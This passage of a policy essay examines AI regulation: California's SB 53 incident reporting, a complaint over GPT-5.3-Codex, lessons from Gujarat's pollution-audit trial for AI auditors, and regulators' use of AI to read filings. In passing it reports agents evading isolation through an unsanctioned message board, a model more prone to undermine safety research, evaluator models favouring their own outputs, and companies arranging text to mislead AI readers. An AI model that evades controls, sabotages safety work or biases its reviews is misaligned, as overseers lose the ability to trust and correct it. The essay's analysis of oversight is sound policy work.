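- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Published accounts of the breach don't describe any deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so only the last definition seems relevant. According to METR, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used an unsanctioned message board, which may count as getting around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI was running a test of hacking, not of deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But a lawyer could argue that the agents hadn't deceived anyone, or that the incident didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. Any notice would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI interpreted the law.

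The breach of an online portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, suggests another gap, in how foreign governments learn of incidents. The breach dates from 18 June 2026, but the Australian government heard about it only on 10 September, 84 days later. The delay alone doesn't show that anyone broke a reporting rule, because that depends on when the responsible company found out. SB 53 would have been little help to Australia in any case. It lets California's officials pass incident notices to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments, even when the victim is abroad.

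American officials have also had to ask for information. After an AI security breach, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined others in a letter to OpenAI, arguing that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The letter suggests that the attorneys general didn't think they already had the information they needed.

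These cases suggest that regulators receive too few notices rather than too many. Drug trial sponsors send the FDA thousands of useless reports because they fear punishment for leaving one out. AI developers face a similar imbalance, since California can fine them for a missing notice but not for an unnecessary one. But a drug company reports that a patient fell ill, often for reasons unrelated to the drug, while an AI developer reports that it lost control of its own product. Even a confidential notice could prompt an investigation, which would burden the developer far more than filling in the form. Because the definitions are narrow, the developer can also make a good case for not reporting. However, this is a small sample of two incidents that became public, and regulators may have received other notices that remain confidential.

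California's first official report should help a little. The state's register of agency reports lists it as due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). It will cover only the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a low number could mean that companies reported few incidents or that Cal OES hadn't reviewed many of the notices it received. The legislature could easily fix this by also asking for the number of notices received.

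California could still receive too many notices, because SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 100,000 of them reports something strange each year. Cal OES would get 5,000 reports, and at 20 minutes each they would fill almost all the working time of one of the two proposed staff. The law only says that the agency *may* review these reports, so a busy office could set them aside, including some from people with no other way to raise an alarm, such as outside security researchers.

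A single notice can also require a lot of reading. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of the Hugging Face breach. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, or about four months of full-time work for both people in the positions proposed for Cal OES. California's form asks for a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so the agency would not receive all 70,000 messages. But staff would have to accept the company's account of them or find someone else to check it.

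### A complaint about OpenAI

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nongovernmental group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

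OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the report published with the model that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has high cyber abilities and can also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own for that long.

The Attorney General doesn't seem to have announced a case or publicly cleared the company in response to the complaint. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. Employees can sue, but only over breaches of the law's whistleblower protections.

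The complaint shows how outside readers can save a regulator work. The Midas Project compared what OpenAI had promised in one public document with what it reported in another, and gave the Attorney General a specific question to investigate. Outsiders could not do this with the summaries that companies send to Cal OES, because those are confidential.

It also shows a weakness in holding companies to promises that they write themselves. OpenAI's defence depends on an unclear sentence in its own framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a company that breaks its own framework, so a court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could still penalise OpenAI. But the dispute gives other companies a reason to write vague promises, because it is harder to show that a vague promise was broken. SB 53 also lets a company change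 its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason.

The penalties probably aren't large enough to discourage this. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million. If the Commission ever fines a developer for breaking a promise, companies will have much more reason to care how officials might read their frameworks, and probably to write them as cautiously as they can.

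## Outside auditors and AI tools as readers

California's emergency services agency expects to have two posts for AI safety. An agency with so few can get more reading done without hiring by relying on outside auditors, who may see company material that the agency never receives, or by having AI tools read what arrives. Either way, officials get a secondhand account of the evidence and need to know how often it is wrong. A large randomised experiment in India measured this for auditors, but there is much less evidence on AI tools.

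### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

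Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost nearer 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The state's pollution regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement, so its staff gave them only a token review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up. The regulator neglected the reports because it didn't believe them, so more reviewers wouldn't have fixed the problem.

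Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random had to use the new system and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

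- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

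Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' own.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit according to auditors, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

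Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while repeat readings showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below that of the other plants. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of roughly 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary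 by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water together, but the effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was less than 50% over. Only the worst polluters therefore had strong reason to fear an honest audit.

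### Which changes mattered

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test them separately.

Several audit firms in the trial worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in 2010). The same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired it directly, so the difference was not only due to the new system attracting more honest firms. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a repeat check.

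Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other, and their reasoning is convincing. If plants chose their auditors, an auditor caught by the repeat checks might still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without the checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. And if a randomly assigned auditor earned less than the work cost, its cheapest option would be to skip the sampling.

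A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a straw man, since anyone could have predicted that auditors would do better once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. He added that independent, randomly assigned audits were already common for small engineering works in some Indian states. It's fair to say that the result is unsurprising, but in most audit markets firms still choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment also measured the size of the problem, which can't be worked out from common sense.

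A tentative estimate puts the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but it relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also require a second check of auditors' work. It is less certain whether the reform's benefits have lasted, because the trial ran for only two years and the people who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with auditors.

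### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, otherwise largely follows those of California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

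The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it obeyed the law, which includes following its own safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining the models' risks and the safeguards against them, but the duty seems narrower than that, so a company whose framework promised little could pass by keeping to it. Even so, such an audit would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor inside OpenAI could have established which safeguards were in place at release.

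An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives more detail. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This prohibits the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor who reports serious violations this year still may not get the contract next year, which is the incentive that corrupted the Gujarat audits. The text also doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

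Under the same text, the developer publishes the audit report and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, but the developer may first redact trade secrets and details that affect security. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. They must review incident notices, but the text does not require them to review audits. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy or keep documents, which would make the audit hard to check later.

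California has regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. A September 2026 law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2029 to set up a public registry of auditors. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so a frontier developer could avoid the system by never commissioning one.

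California's rules on auditor independence are stricter in places than those in the Illinois text. Auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. But the agency would have trouble learning of a lenient audit, because the auditor gives the report to the audited company and the law doesn't require either of them to send it to the state.

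California also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years. A single audit meant to satisfy both states could be difficult if the developer forbade copying, as the Illinois text permits.

### Promises by the companies

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

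| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | The regulator |
| Illinois, earlier text | The developer | The developer | No official body | The public and two state offices, with redactions |
| California registry | Normally the audited company | Normally the audited company | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The audited company |
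| Embedded evaluators | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule |
| White House accord | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule, though Trump promised an overseer | No legal rule |

Embedded evaluators could be more useful than yearly auditors, because they can see tests as they happen and ask about a result before the company has decided how to present it. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to sympathize with them, and a company that invited evaluators voluntarily can send them away. An evaluator who is free to speak to a regulator without the company's permission would tell the regulator much more than one who reports only to the company.

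None of these arrangements copies the parts of the Gujarat trial that probably mattered. A state could copy some of those parts fairly cheaply. For example, it could charge developers a fixed fee, pay auditors from a fund of those fees and assign an auditor to each developer. Few firms understand frontier models, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems, so the state would have to assign auditors for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

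Repeat checks are harder for AI audits than for chimney measurements, where two engineers can expect similar numbers, because two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a company took "appropriate" care. The checks would work best on the parts of an audit with a definite answer. For example, a government institute could rerun one in five of the tests in a model report, or confirm that the safeguards listed in a framework were switched on. The Gujarat results also suggest that honest audits will do little to change a developer's behavior if it faces only a small penalty.

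### What agencies use AI to read

In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI tool built on a language model. The agency said Elsa could summarise adverse event reports and compare drug labels, among other tasks. Before the launch, the FDA quoted an official who said AI had let him do review work in minutes that used to take three days. This is one person's impression of one kind of task, and it leaves out the time needed to check the result.

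CNN reported in July 2025 that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that didn't exist and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that the tool could make things up, as other language models do. Neither the FDA's claims about speed nor the employees' complaints included an error rate, so they don't show whether Elsa saves time after staff correct its mistakes.

Other agencies have been more cautious or have given AI a smaller role. The SEC has set up an AI office, but in mid-2025 the division that reviews filings was still only considering machine learning. The EPA's automated emails about chemical notices help staff find a document but don't interpret it.

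Facts that an AI tool invents are easier to catch than facts it overlooks. Suppose a tool extracts 500 facts from a year's AI safety reports and gets 98% of them right. If it gives a page number for each, a reviewer who spends two minutes on every fact will find the ten wrong ones in about 17 hours. Reading all the reports would take about 173 hours, by the estimate in the previous section. But to find what the tool overlooked, people still have to read some of the reports themselves.

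### Whether length still matters

In 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins was considering cutting what companies must disclose, partly because their filings had become so long. He brought the energy company Entergy's 1,000-page annual report to a congressional hearing as a prop. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, replied that machines could analyse such a document in minutes. Sandy Peters, who works on financial reporting policy at the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, recounts the exchange in an opinion piece for CFO.com and agrees with Foster. She argues that page counts are largely irrelevant to investors because they now use software to see which risks a company has added or reworded since last year.

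The SEC's other argument is about the cost of writing the documents. Its chief economist, Joshua White, says in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) that a company also has to verify each disclosure and stand behind it. Atkins put the total cost of annual reports at $2.7 billion a year, without giving a source. Peters answers that this is about 0.002% of the value of American capital markets, but she is comparing a yearly expense with a stock of wealth. The $2.7 billion averages about $365,000 for each of 7,400 companies, which is trivial for Entergy but could be a burden for a small company. Peters's stronger argument is that the SEC hasn't shown that shorter filings would persuade more companies to list their shares.

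Machine reading weakens the case that length alone hides information, at least when the reader knows what to look for. But length can still do harm. Companies also increasingly use AI to prepare their filings, which makes padding easier, and a longer document gives a company more places to put a fact where the software will miss it.

### How companies write for machines

Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try to get a more favourable reading of a company's annual report from an AI model by rearranging the content without rewriting it. They might move a later section to the front, for instance. This works on some models because they give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies already draft filings so that AI models miss or play down bad news, but it names none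 of them, so it's hard to tell how common this is.

An earlier generation of software provides better evidence. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) used the SEC's download records to estimate how much of each company's readership was automated. Companies that expected more machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in company reports, and investors' programs began counting them. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words, compared with words that only a general-purpose dictionary counts as negative.

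The gap between the two lists suggests that companies were writing for the software. If they had simply had less bad news to report, they should have used fewer negative words of every kind.

Some of this adaptation is useful to a regulator, since a cleanly formatted report is easier to search. Modern language models are harder to fool by replacing one word with another. But companies can buy access to the models their readers use and test drafts until one gets a favorable summary.

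A regulator can undo some of the advantage by shuffling the sections. In an invented example, a model misses a serious problem 5% of the time when it appears near the start or end of a report, and 20% of the time when it appears in the middle third. A company that puts its worst result in the middle gets the 20%. If the regulator reads the sections in random order, the chance of a miss is

(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 10%

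Shuffling halves the risk in this case. Repeating it several times should reduce the risk further, though not by half each time, because a model that misreads a paragraph once will often misread it again. Shuffling can also cause new mistakes if a section makes sense only after the one before it.

### Reading a developer's report with its own model

An AI regulator that buys a reading tool will probably buy it, directly or through a contractor, from a company it supervises. When the FDA launched Elsa, press reports said it was built on Anthropic's Claude. This creates little conflict of interest for the FDA, which mostly regulates other industries, but the European AI Office would have a serious one if it used Claude to judge Anthropic's model reports.

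A model that reads its own developer's disclosures might favour that developer, even if nobody intended it to. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. If a developer's staff draft a system card with the help of their own model, the same model may rate the card too highly. The experiment used short summaries rather than safety reports, so it is a reason to test for this bias but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

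Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If a developer used its model to look for weaknesses in its own tests, a regulator that checks the tests with the same model is likely to miss the same weaknesses the developer missed. Newer models may also undermine the review. The UK's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 more likely than older versions to undermine safety research, which is similar to reviewing a safety report for a regulator. If the tool runs on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to see what the regulator is asking about its competitors.

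Using a second model from a different company helps with most of these problems. If each model misses 10% of the faults in a report and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the faults will get past both. Their mistakes probably are related, since developers train models on much of the same text. If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, 5% will get past both, which is still a clear improvement. For confidential reports, the regulator could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. Such a model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but its developer can't see how the regulator uses it or change it without warning.

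The regulator can also test its tool the way the Gujarat trial tested auditors. Staff plant errors in old reports, such as a score that doesn't match its table or a missing safeguard, and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, its true success rate on errors of that kind is probably between about 79% and 96%. Staff would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, and keep the planted errors secret from developers. The regulator would also have to keep some specialists rather than replace them all with software, because the test needs people who know which errors matter.
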